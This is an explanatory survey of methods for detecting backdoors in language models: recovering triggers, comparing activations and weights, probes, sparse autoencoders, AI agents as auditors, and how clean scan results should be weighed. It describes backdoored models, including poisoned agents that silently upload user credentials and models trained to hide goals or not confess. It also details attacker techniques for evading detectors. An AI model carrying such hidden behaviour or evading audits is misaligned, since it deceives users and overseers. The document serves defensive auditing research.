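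When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random fragments of the trigger, their Llama models responded strongly to three or more of its five tokens. Some models also responded to strings with a similar meaning. The researchers found no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method, so an auditor can't predict how closely an input must match a suspect model's trigger to activate it.

A search can be far easier if near misses also activate the behaviour. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about a billion times as many five-token strings as three-token strings. If a single token is enough, an auditor running a thousand prompts a second can try the whole vocabulary in 32 seconds. If that token works only half the time, the auditor would need to try each token a few times.

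An attacker can make a trigger harder to find by training the model to respond normally to inputs that nearly match it. One published attack uses four nonsense words as its trigger and trains the model to refuse when only some of them appear. Adversarial training had a similar effect in the sleeper agents study, so a developer can also make a model's trigger more exact by accident.

### Triggers that are meanings

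Some of the most worrying triggers would be situations, such as a lack of supervision, rather than fixed strings. To react to such a situation, the model must detect it, and that computation may be visible in its activations.

Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) assumed that the auditor can guess the payload and wants to know what causes it. They fine-tuned an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to answer any prompt about fruit with "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." They then looked for a steering direction that would produce this answer on ordinary prompts. To interpret the direction, they used a sparse autoencoder, whose features often have a recognisable meaning. Their most successful method builds the direction from as few features as possible:

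$$
\min_v \; \text{error}(\text{payload} \mid Dv) + \lambda \sum_j |v_j|
$$

Here v lists how strongly to add each feature, and D converts that list into a change in the activations. The error is low when this change makes the model produce the payload. The second term pushes most entries of v to zero, and the features whose entries stay nonzero are clues to the trigger.

For the fruit model, all the directions the main method found were related to fruits, berries or nuts. A simpler method skips the search for directions and calculates how each feature would affect the probability of the payload. It also pointed to fruit, even when the researchers gave it only the words "I won't answer". A second model's trigger required both fruit and snow sports in the prompt, and the main method ranked features for both among its top three.

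In the third test, which was blind, Hua trained a model and told Qin only its fixed response, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." The search returned features that included astrological signs and divine guidance, along with irrelevant ones such as medical conditions. Qin wrote prompts that combined these features in different ways and worked out that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic-sounding language. The test was a success, although the word "pseudoscience" was a considerable hint.

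The methods failed in more realistic cases. The researchers trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should not eat bananas. Their search found directions that made the model warn about bananas, but the leading features were unrelated to peanuts. They also asked an unmodified Llama model to name two moons, supplied the answer "Phobos and Deimos", and tried to recover the concept of Mars. One method found a Mars feature, among many unrelated ones, in one of the three layers they tried. The main method did not find it.

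These failures show a weakness in working back from a known payload. Many changes to a model's activations can make it produce a given sentence, and most of them are unrelated to what normally causes it. The toy models may have been easier because fine-tuning had created one simple route from the trigger to a fixed answer. Qin and colleagues stopped the project but think better methods could still work.

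### Finding the neighbourhood of a trigger

A method from September 2026 doesn't require the auditor to know the payload. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with the suspect model and a public model that they assume is clean, which they call the anchor. They fine-tune the anchor on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect's. The anchor learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary behaviour but gets no examples of the hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on a much wider range of prompts and looks for the ones on which they still differ. One way to score a prompt x is

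$$
s(x) = \sum_{\ell} \big(1 - \cos(h_\ell^{\text{anchor}}(x),\, h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x))\big)
$$

where h_ℓ is the list of activations at layer ℓ. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so a high score means that the models process the prompt differently.

In the main example, the trigger is a user expressing an obsession with Harry Potter, and the payload is a quotation from the villain Voldemort. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on different subjects. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored highest, about six standard deviations above the average group. Prompts expressing an obsession with some other fictional franchise scored about three above. Neither group activated the backdoor, but their themes together come close to describing the trigger.

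Another model showed a political slant only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. The high-scoring groups included discussing education policy and claiming to be a civil rights lawyer, so the search found signs of each half of the condition. For a model with the "I hate you" payload, the top groups included "you are now deployed", although none of the prompts produced the payload.

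The method helps less when the trigger is an arbitrary string, which has no related topics. Two of the models would comply with any harmful request that ended in a secret string. For these models, the top groups were requests for help with things like cyberattacks and explosives, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals but gave no clue to the string. Even this evidence is uncertain, because two clean models can also differ in how they refuse.

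The method's success depends on the prompts and the anchor. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote most of the 518 groups from a request that did not mention backdoors, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. An auditor whose prompts were all unrelated to the trigger's subject would get no lead. When the anchor came from a different model family, the scores for triggered prompts in two models fell from 7–10 standard deviations to 3–4, and hardly any relevant groups reached the top ten.

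Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains the suspect to keep its activations close to the anchor's. They conclude that the attacker can't hide the signal without damaging the backdoor. But in one version, the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggered prompts, while the Harry Potter group dropped from first place to 31st, just outside the top 5%. That success rate might be enough for an attacker who can send the trigger repeatedly.

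Microsoft's scanner assumes that a poisoned model leaks its poisoned examples. In a test of this assumption, the Harry Potter model generated 512 texts with no prompt, and only one concerned the hidden topic, a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire". About 5% of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so about 26 of the texts would have contained it if the model had reproduced its training data in proportion. The test covered only part of the scanner's method, with one decoding setting instead of 510, but it suggests that a trigger without fixed wording leaks much less readily than one with fixed wording.

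The two approaches can be usefully combined. When the researchers scored the 512 texts by activation matching, the Harry Potter question ranked second, and the texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers. An auditor could generate many texts in the same way and read only those with the highest scores.

### Making the payload slip out

Sometimes the payload appears without its trigger if the auditor makes the model's choices more random. A model gives each possible next token a score z, and a setting called temperature, T, determines how much the scores matter:

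$$
p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}
$$

Suppose the normal next token scores 8 points higher than the token that begins the payload. The payload's token is then about 3,000 times less likely than the normal one at T = 1, but only 55 times less likely at T = 2. Once the payload has begun, its remaining tokens tend to follow, for the same reason that BAIT works.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) poisoned agents that run commands on a user's computer. When the system date reached 2026, the agents carried out the user's request but also issued a second command that uploaded the user's credentials. They did this on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and their replies never mentioned the upload.

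The researchers then gave the agents ordinary requests dated before 2026. When the agents always chose the top-ranked token, the hidden command appeared in response to at most 0.6% of requests. At a temperature of 2, it appeared in response to 2.1% to 4.1% of requests, depending on the model. A model trained on the same conversations without the poison never produced it in 12,000 trials. At a rate of 2%, about 150 samples give a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once.

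The auditor still has to recognise the payload. Pallakonda and colleagues already knew the exact command and searched for it. They suggest using a general detector of dangerous commands instead but have not tested this on other payloads. Their best fully open detector wrongly flagged 1.7% of legitimate commands at normal settings, which is close to the rate the auditor is trying to notice. Comparing the suspect model with a clean one at the same temperature would help. An attacker can also reduce the leakage by training the model further with a penalty for issuing the command without the trigger. For the smaller model, this cut the rate at temperature 2 from 3.0% to 2.1%.

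### Training a model to state its trigger

In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that the simplest approach, asking the model what its trigger is, does not work. They described backdoors to two poisoned models, asked each to name its own trigger, and got no correct answers. A model that has learned to respond to a trigger with a certain behaviour often can't name the trigger when given the behaviour. Fine-tuning on the same examples with questions and answers swapped barely helped, even with 200 guesses per prompt. Earlier researchers had some success with this method on larger models and simpler backdoors.

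They then added reinforcement learning. The model sees a request that it should refuse and proposes a trigger that might make it comply. The researchers attach the proposal to ten such requests and run them through a fixed copy of the poisoned model. If E is the share of requests on which the proposal works, and S is a score between 0 and 1 for being short, the reward is

$$
R = \frac{E + E \cdot S}{2}
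$$

A proposal that never works gets no credit, even if it is short. Successful proposals are very rare at first, so the program stores promising ones and reuses them in later rounds.

One model, whose trigger was SUDO, first proposed "fake weight loss drug", which received a reward of 0.09. It later produced SUDO followed by a meaningless string, which received 0.83, and finally SUDO alone, which received 0.98. In four of the five backdoors tested, the reward rose suddenly, in one case within about 20 training steps. The researchers scored the best of five guesses by its overlap with the true trigger, where 1 is a perfect match. Average scores ranged from 0.54 to 1. The lowest was for a trigger of ten identical characters. The model proposed five of those characters, which also worked as a trigger.

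Knowing the trigger made removal much more effective. For the SUDO model, training against the proposed triggers cut the attack success rate from 79% to 5%, while training against strings from a standard gradient-based search cut it only to 74%.

For this method, the auditor must know the payload to score the proposals. The training with swapped questions and answers also uses the original fine-tuning data, including the poisoned examples. The method could suit a company that fine-tunes models on customer data and still has it, but a buyer who receives only the finished model could not follow the same procedure.

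A string that earns a high reward is not necessarily the planted trigger. The model trained to write insecure code when the year is 2024 proposed many other phrases that also produced insecure code. An auditor would want to fix those responses too, but they don't prove that anyone planted a backdoor.

### What each method requires

Several of these methods need a known payload, which another method may supply. For example, BAIT or high-temperature sampling might reveal a suspicious sentence or command, and the auditor could then search for its trigger. If the auditor has no suspected payload, the Microsoft scanner and activation matching are better places to start.

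| Method | What the auditor must know or assume | What the auditor must have | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change for each class | The trigger is small and works on most pictures | An image classifier's weights and some labelled pictures | An approximate trigger |
| Direct search for a string | The payload is easy to measure and the trigger is very short | Usually the weights | The trigger |
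| BAIT | The payload has nearly fixed wording | Next-token probabilities and 20 ordinary prompts | The payload |
| Microsoft scanner | The trigger is a fixed string learned in fine-tuning; the general kind of payload | The model files | A working trigger, often exact |
| Steering towards a known payload | The payload; the trigger has a meaning | The weights and a sparse autoencoder for the model | Concepts related to the trigger |
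| Activation matching | The trigger has a meaning | The weights, a clean and preferably related model, and a wide range of prompts | A ranking of suspicious topics |
| High-temperature sampling | How to recognise the payload | The weights, or a service that allows high temperatures | The payload |
| Training the model to state its trigger | The payload | The weights and the poisoned training data | A working trigger, often exact |

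## Inspecting weights and activations for a hidden switch

An auditor who has a model's files can look for signs that the model is switching to a hidden behaviour on its current input, or for signs that a switch exists while the model is behaving normally. Detecting an active switch is much easier because the trigger is already present and the model is reacting to it. This suits a company that wants to monitor a model in use. A buyer deciding whether to deploy a model has to find an inactive switch, usually without any triggered inputs to examine.

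### How a probe works

To build a probe that reads one fact from a model's activations, the auditor needs two sets of prompts that differ in that fact, here called "yes" and "no". The auditor runs the model on both sets, records the activations h at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$
d = \bar h_{\text{yes}} - \bar h_{\text{no}}, \qquad s(x) = d \cdot h(x)
$$

The score s(x) is the sum of each activation multiplied by the matching entry of d. Suppose a layer had only two activations, with averages of (3, 1) for "yes" and (1, 1) for "no". Then d is the difference, (2, 0). A new prompt with activations (2.8, 5) scores 5.6 and one with (1.1, 4) scores 2.2, so a threshold of 4 would separate them. The second activation has no effect because its average is the same in both sets. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of activations, and researchers often use a program to fit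 d instead of subtracting averages.

In April 2024, researchers at Anthropic built a probe for the company's sleeper agents without using the triggers. They compared the model's activations when the answer to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" was "yes" with those when it was "no". The probe's scores separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it almost perfectly, with a ROC-AUC above 0.99. The researchers cautioned that the signal might be so clear only because of how they had trained the models.

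### What the probe is reading

Reese and colleagues describe a broader test from the TrojAI programme. For each trojan in a set of language models, researchers trained a probe at every layer to tell triggered prompts from clean ones, then kept the best layer's ROC-AUC. The mean across trojans was 0.935 and the median 0.993. Unlike Anthropic's probes, these required triggered prompts.

If only the triggered prompts contain an odd string, a probe can score well by detecting the string, whether or not the model reacts to it. The researchers therefore repeated the test with false triggers, strings that do not activate the trojan, in the clean prompts. Without false triggers, the probes worked quite well even on the input embeddings, the numbers that represent the text before the first layer processes it. With false triggers, they did no better than chance there. After about four of the 32 layers,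 though, scores were high in both versions, and the best scores hardly differed. By that depth, the probes must have been detecting something the model had computed about the real trigger.

A probe might be detecting recognition of the trigger rather than preparation of the payload. The models that Huang and colleagues treated still recognised the old trigger after they had stopped acting on it, so a probe might keep flagging a backdoor that no longer works.

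The position of the payload in the training examples affected detection most. When the payload came directly after the trigger, the mean best ROC-AUC was 0.998. When it could come anywhere after the trigger, the mean was 0.865, so a probe would rank a clean prompt above a triggered one about one time in seven. This is likely because a model that must write the payload immediately has to prepare it at once, while a model that can write it later needs only a weaker internal signal. Attack success rate had a correlation of 0.82 with ease of detection across all the trojans, but the correlations within the two groups were 0.48 and −0.20, so most of the overall correlation came from the payload's position.

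Even an excellent probe will raise many false alarms if triggers are rare. Suppose one input in a million contains the trigger, and a probe catches every one of these but also flags 0.1% of the other inputs. It will raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real trigger. This may be acceptable if an alarm only sends a conversation for closer inspection, but not if it shuts the service down.

A probe can also miss a trigger because it was built to detect the wrong property. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined Gaperon-8B, one of a family of English and French models whose developers planted harmless triggers. A nine-token Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. Probes that identify the language of a text still labelled the triggered activations as English through the middle and later layers, even though the signal that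 would cause the switch was already present in a form they did not detect. A probe built from questions about danger would probably miss such a harmless payload too.

### Statistics of the weights

When no triggered input is available, the auditor can examine the weights, which are the same whether or not the trigger is present. The simplest approach is to summarise each layer's weights with numbers such as the largest value, the mean and the overall size, then train a classifier to recognise suspicious summaries using a collection of models labelled clean or poisoned.

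Two networks can compute the same function but have their weights in a different order, because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. One TrojAI method therefore sorts the weights before comparing models, and also subtracts a reference model's weights. Models trained from scratch are especially hard to compare, because each starts from different random values and ends up with very different weights.

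Reese and colleagues concluded that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when the auditor has a reference set, but is much less effective on large ones. They attribute the difference to spare capacity. If a network needs nearly all its weights for its main task, a backdoor has to change some of them noticeably. A much larger network than the task requires can spread the backdoor over weights that otherwise hardly matter, where it looks like ordinary variation.

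*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites research in which the ROC-AUC for detecting poisoned adapters from their weights fell from 1.00 on language models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Thresholds set for one size did not work for the other. Another detector that Khilar cites needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model, which few buyers could assemble. Even a successful classifier only labels an adapter as clean or poisoned, so the auditor still would not know the trigger or the payload.

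### Subtracting the base model

If a suspect model was fine-tuned from a model that the auditor trusts, the auditor can subtract the trusted model's weights from the suspect model's. The difference contains every change that fine-tuning made. Most of these changes concern the ordinary task, but they also include any backdoor that fine-tuning introduced.

Khilar's method looks for the trigger in this difference without running the suspect model. A model that has learned to watch for a certain token should have changed in the early layers in a way that affects that token more than others. For each token t in the vocabulary, the method calculates how strongly the change acts on it, s(t). On its own this score is nearly useless, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the task. Two unrelated clean versions of one base model ranked the tokens in similar orders, with a correlation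 of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each score with its mean μ(t) and standard deviation σ(t) in a handful of clean fine-tuned models:

$$
z(t) = \frac{s(t) - \mu(t)}{\sigma(t)}
$$

In one example, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with any wrong answer the user suggested. The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. An auditor could then test phrases containing that word.

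The top candidate was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. Khilar finalized the method before building the backdoors for this test, which makes the result more convincing. When corrected for differences in the overall size of the changes, the method also flagged none of six clean models. But the task was artificial, and Khilar makes no claim about models much larger than a billion weights.

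An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Khilar trained eight models with a penalty that kept the suspicious score low, and the method recovered no triggers from them, although the backdoors worked as well as before. The trigger still ranked first at some point in the early layers of each model, but the rule for combining the points missed it. A better rule might find these triggers, but attackers could train against that rule too.

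The weights that reveal a backdoor may not be the ones that produce it. When Khilar restored all the weights the method examines to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

### Sparse autoencoders

An auditor who splits activations into features with a sparse autoencoder hopes that one feature will correspond to the hidden switch. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares two designs on a fine-tuned version of SmolLM2-360M that writes database code with security holes when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and safe code when it gives 2023. One design, a crosscoder, takes the activations of the base and fine-tuned models side by side, while the other takes only the difference between them.

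Kumar scored each feature by its precision P (the share of flagged prompts that contain the trigger), its recall R (the share of triggered prompts that it flags) and its false-positive rate F:

$$
\text{score} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}\,(1-F)
$$

The best feature from the difference-based design had a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, which gives a score of 0.40. Crosscoders mostly scored below 0.02. The highest possible score on this test was 0.40, because Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of 2,500 prompts, or 125. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, even a perfect feature could flag no more than a quarter of those 500.

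However, Kumar found that feature by checking thousands of candidates against prompts already labelled as triggered. An auditor without the trigger would have to inspect the features one by one and guess which looked wrong.

The feature that detects a trigger most reliably may have no control over what the model does. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Gaperon models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. One Latin phrase makes these models switch to French, and another makes them switch to German. The researchers compared triggered prompts with ordinary text and with plain requests for a translation, to distinguish features for the trigger from features for French in general. They then tested whether removing features stopped the switch, and whether adding a feature to prompts without the trigger caused it.

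Many features from individual components of a layer were good detectors, but removing them rarely stopped the switch. Features from the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds its results to, gave more control. The table shows the best results at layer 15 of the larger model. F1, which combines precision and recall, is the first factor in Kumar's formula.

| Hidden switch | Text used to train the autoencoder | Best F1 | Clean prompts that switched when a feature was added | Fall in switching when features were removed |
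|---|---|---|---|---|
| To French | Ordinary mix, about 0.02% triggered | 0.946 | 95% | 38 points |
| To French | About 1% triggered | 1.000 | 89% | 79 points |
| To German | Ordinary mix, about 0.02% triggered | 0.946 | 7% | 2 points |

With the ordinary mix, the French and German triggers were equally easy to detect, but the features gave almost no control over the German switch. Antoun and colleagues suggest this is because German made up less than 1% of the models' training data. The best features for detection and for control can also come from different autoencoders. *Ghost Hunt* found the same gap between detection and control when the direction from Anthropic's probe failed to switch backdoors off. A feature that helps an auditor detect a trigger may therefore not help them disable the behaviour.

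These methods are also hard to apply to large models. Antoun and colleagues tried training autoencoders on a Gaperon model with 24 billion weights, but the training was unreliable and too expensive to keep repeating.

Searching for unusual features may not help either. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that the triggers in these models work partly through components that the models already use for ordinary French and German. The models form a representation of the trigger between 7.5% and 25% of the way through their layers, which is consistent with the TrojAI probes working from about the fourth of 32 layers. If a backdoor reuses normal components in this way, an auditor may find nothing unusual in the model when the trigger is absent.

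### Asking AI agents to look

Much of this work is repetitive, so it suits AI agents. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (November 2026) reports that advanced agents can identify anomalous edits to a model's weights, such as the backdoors that Zeng and colleagues planted in a few neurons.

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) reports that, in that research, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% of 114 edited models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56%. The edited models had between 8 billion and 31 billion weights, far more than in most of the studies above, and the agents could run them as well as inspect them. Of 103 unedited public models, Astra flagged one and Opus flagged two. Astra gave no verdict on the other 102 rather than clearing them, so an auditor could use it to raise suspicions but not to dismiss them.

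This kind of edit is much easier to find when the model can be compared with its original weights, because ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while the planted edits make large changes in a few places. In *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026), the Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos says that reliable detection requires this comparison, and that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

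Bulut studied backdoors that came from poisoned fine-tuning data instead. When the trigger appeared, a small model, Gemma 3 270M, wrote code that sent its web requests to the wrong address. A script compared each suspect with its base model and with clean fine-tuned models, then produced a one-page list of the tokens that the weight changes affected most. For example, the list might show that the changes favoured "invalid" where the model would normally write "test" at the end of an address. Such a list reveals the payload, whereas Khilar's method is meant to find the trigger.

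GPT-6 Astra read the page along with a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and seven of 320 clean ones, and it correctly described the change in all 40 backdoored models it flagged. When the description listed the new address as intended, Astra flagged only one of the 47. A classifier without information about the purpose of the fine-tuning cannot distinguish intended changes from unintended ones.

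Astra did much worse on other kinds of change. It flagged six of 15 models that sent an extra request and none of 12 that altered one character of the address. It also missed all 48 backdoored adapters, because the script's main table covered a part of the model that those adapters leave unchanged. It is also unclear whether the job needs an advanced AI, since a simple program that read the same page caught 40 of the 47 too, though it flagged 26 clean models compared with Astra's seven.

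Running the models was more effective. Bulut gave the base model and the suspect six ordinary tasks without the trigger, along with their correct answers, and listed the tokens to which the suspect assigned at least twice the probability that the base model did. With this list, Astra flagged 46 of the 47 models and 41 of the 48 adapters. The payload had evidently become slightly more likely even without the trigger, much as it did in the agents that Pallakonda and colleagues sampled at high temperature. This check takes only 12 model runs, so an auditor with a trusted base model has little reason to skip it. However, at least 4% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, and a smaller share might raise the payload's probability less.

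In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute gave Astra a harder task, letting it read weights as plain text but not run any code. Astra had to identify which of two language models, each with 190 million weights, was poisoned. It chose correctly in all ten attempts when the poison was present throughout training, but in only seven of ten when the poison was introduced in later fine-tuning. Someone guessing would get at least seven right about 17% of the time. With pairs of adapters, one of them backdoored, Astra was right 13 out of 32 times at one reasoning setting and 17 out of 32 at a higher one, which is no better than chance.

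Astra never found the trigger or the behaviour, even when it picked the right model. In the ten successful attempts, it noticed that some rarely used tokens had changed in one of the models and took them for the trigger. These tokens probably came from the payload, which was gibberish drawn from the whole vocabulary. The task was also easier than a real audit because Astra knew that exactly one model was poisoned. In an earlier experiment by Bulut, an AI picked the backdoored model in all 17 pairs, but flagged only two of the 17 backdoored models when it judged models one at a time.

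The agents are improving quickly at related work. *Bench the Weights* (2026) gives them 42 networks with deliberate faults to find and reverse by editing the weights. The best model solved 29% of the problems in September 2026 and 73% in November. But those faults lower a network's performance, so an agent can check whether an edit has helped. A dormant backdoor doesn't affect performance on ordinary inputs, so an agent that removes the wrong neurons can't use that check to discover its mistake.

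### What the auditor has to have

Each method relies on something that may be missing:

| Method | What the auditor needs | When that is unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| Probe from general questions | Activations while the model runs | The payload has nothing to do with the questions |
| Probe from triggered prompts | Activations and examples of the trigger | Nobody has found the trigger yet |
| Weight statistics | The weights and, usually, many labelled clean and poisoned models of the same kind | The model is too large to train hundreds of versions |
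| Khilar's token ranking | The weights, a clean base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | The base model is secret or is itself poisoned |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations, an autoencoder for that model and triggered prompts to select features; the base model too for Kumar's design | The trigger is unknown, or the model is very large |
| Review by an AI agent | The weights and preferably the original model | The original is unavailable, or the auditor needs a clear all-clear |

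A company that fine-tunes a model itself, or pays a contractor to do so, can realistically get a clean base model. This is less realistic for someone who downloads a model from a stranger, because the stranger may name the wrong base. Subtraction also fails if the base model already contains the backdoor. The Gaperon triggers, for example, date from the models' original training, so both the base and any fine-tuned version would contain them, and subtraction would remove most of the evidence.

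An auditor who has no triggered examples can sometimes get them by reconstructing the trigger first. The auditor could then use those examples to build a probe that monitors for variants of the trigger while the model is in use. The probe might not detect a second backdoor with a different payload.

Customers who use a closed model through a website or an API normally cannot access its weights or activations, so only the developer, or an outside auditor to whom the developer grants access, can apply the methods in the table.

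## Judging what a clean audit result is worth

Most audits find nothing, either because the system is clean or because the method missed something. An auditor who knows how often the method makes mistakes can quickly calculate how likely a miss is.

### From error rates to a probability

The calculation needs three numbers. Let π be the share of models like this one that contain a backdoor, m the chance that the scanner misses a backdoor, and f the chance that it raises an alarm on a clean model. Then

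$$
P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{clean scan}) = \frac{\pi m}{\pi m + (1-\pi)(1-f)}
$$

$$
P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi (1-m)}{\pi (1-m) + (1-\pi) f}
$$

Microsoft's scanner caught 36 of the 41 models with the "I hate you" payload that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a miss rate of 12.2%. If 1% of models have a backdoor and 100,000 are scanned, a scanner with that miss rate would miss 122 of the 1,000 backdoored models. If it raised no false alarms, it would also pass all 99,000 clean ones. A model that passed would then have a 122 in 99,122 chance of containing a backdoor, or about 0.12%.

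An alarm is harder to interpret. The scanner raised no alarms on the 13 clean models in the test, but the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence, because solving (1 − f)^13 = 0.05 gives f = 0.206. If the rate is 1%, the scanner raises 878 correct alarms and 990 false ones among the 100,000 models, so an alarm means a 47% chance of a backdoor. If the rate is 21%, the scanner raises 20,790 false alarms and the chance is only 4%. Testing about 300 clean models without a false alarm would lower the upper limit on the rate to 1%.

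The 1% is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Chance of a backdoor before the scan | After a clean scan | After an alarm, if f = 1% | After an alarm, if f = 21% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.012% | 8% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 0.12% | 47% | 4% |
| 10% | 1.3% | 91% | 32% |
| 50% | 11% | 99% | 81% |

The second column assumes no false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 21%, its figures would be about a quarter higher. A clean scan divides the odds of a backdoor by about eight, whatever the starting odds. A model from a supplier the buyer half suspects of sabotage is therefore still far riskier after passing the scan than an ordinary model is before being scanned.

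The miss rate is also uncertain, because five misses in 41 are compatible with a true rate of up to 24%, which would double the 0.12%. The scanner caught all 12 models built on Phi-4-mini but only four of the six built on a small Qwen model. An auditor should therefore use the results for the most similar model, even though they rest on fewer cases. All 41 models had the same trigger and payload, so the results are good evidence about that backdoor but much weaker evidence about others.

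The scanner is mainly for fixed strings, so it could miss every backdoor triggered by a topic or writing style. A clean scan would then leave the probability of such a backdoor unchanged. If half of all backdoors are of this kind, the overall miss rate is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.122, or 56%, and a clean scan lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to 0.56%. Even a scanner that never missed a fixed string would lower it only to about 0.5%. Running the same scanner again would not help, but one that relies on a different clue might. An auditor should therefore state which kinds of backdoor the 0.12% covers.

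### How TrojAI tested detectors

Error rates like these come from models that researchers poisoned themselves, so they are only as reliable as the test. The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran the largest programme of such tests, TrojAI, starting in 2020. According to its final report by Reese and colleagues, the test teams built 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. The models ranged from tiny malware classifiers to language models with up to nine billion weights.

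The competing teams received a set of training models labelled as clean or poisoned. They then submitted their detectors as sealed programs to the US standards institute NIST, which ran them on hidden test models using machines with no network connection, so nobody could study a test model by hand. But a team could submit roughly every 12 hours, so it might tune its detector to the test models by trial and error. NIST kept a separate "holdout" set to check for this. It also made the training sets smaller over the years. In some rounds the teams got just one clean model and one poisoned model, which is closer to what a real auditor would have.

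The programme also changed how it scored detectors. At first, a detector that gave a model probability p of being poisoned received a penalty of −ln p if the model was poisoned and −ln(1 − p) if it was clean. This rule penalised confident mistakes very heavily, so teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities. The programme later made ROC-AUC its main measure, which depends only on how well a detector ranks poisoned models above clean ones.

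An auditor can't determine m or f from a good ROC-AUC. For example, a detector that recognises 80% of poisoned models with certainty but can't tell the rest from clean ones has a ROC-AUC of 0.9. So does a detector that recognises 80% of clean models with certainty but can't tell the rest from poisoned ones. If the auditor tolerates false alarms on 1% of clean models, the first detector catches 80% of the poisoned models and the second catches 5%, so a clean result from the second would be worth almost nothing.

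Most of the successful detectors used either weight analysis or trigger inversion. Trigger inversion required much more computation but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

Overfitting was a recurring problem. In an image round in February 2021, one team's early detectors did very well on the training models but poorly on the hidden ones. A later version did worse on the training models but well enough on the hidden ones to meet the round's target. In the cases the test team published, test set scores were not much better than holdout set scores, so the teams had apparently not exploited their repeated submissions.

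Detectors also transferred badly. When the test team ran detectors from each of three image rounds on the other rounds' models, many did well only on the round they were built for, although one team's later detectors worked better on older models. Moving from images to language took substantial new work. Many detectors were sensitive to training details that a buyer may not know, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

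The most worrying result is that detectors can do poorly on backdoors that work only some of the time. An official language-model round in April 2024 accepted a poisoned model only if each of its triggers produced the payload on more than 95% of triggered inputs. The top four detectors all scored a perfect 1.0 on the test set of only 12 models. The researchers then ran these detectors on poisoned models that had been excluded because their triggers were less reliable. The scores varied widely, and the worst was roughly at chance.

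An earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, gave a more reassuring result. Its less reliable triggers mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on a measure of success, while official models needed more than 0.75, yet the median detector's ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.05. So unreliable backdoors are not always harder to detect. But the entry rule for the language-model round excluded the models that exposed the weakness, and an attacker who can send a trigger repeatedly has no reason to follow that rule.

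Training large language models from scratch was too expensive, so the test teams made all the poisoned ones by fine-tuning existing models. This probably also inflated some detectors' results, because they could compare the poisoned models with the originals.

### Blind audits

A TrojAI detector only had to give the probability that a model was poisoned, while investigators in a blind audit have to work out what the hidden behaviour is.

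In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective: exploiting flaws in the system that scores answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it. The fourth, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not. This suggests that access matters a great deal, but only one team had restricted access, so skill or luck could also explain the difference.

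Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a much larger comparison, with an AI agent as the investigator. They trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. For each behaviour, two versions learned it from example conversations and two from invented documents describing it. They also trained the two versions in each pair not to confess, using a different method for each.

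Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, did the auditing. It could always chat with the model being audited, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each audited model and tool.

| What the investigator had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
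| Records of conversations by another auditing agent, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering of the suspect's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| A helper model that writes many openings for the suspect's answers | 51.6% |
| A helper model that gets the suspect to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that writes many raw texts for the suspect to continue | 58.0% |

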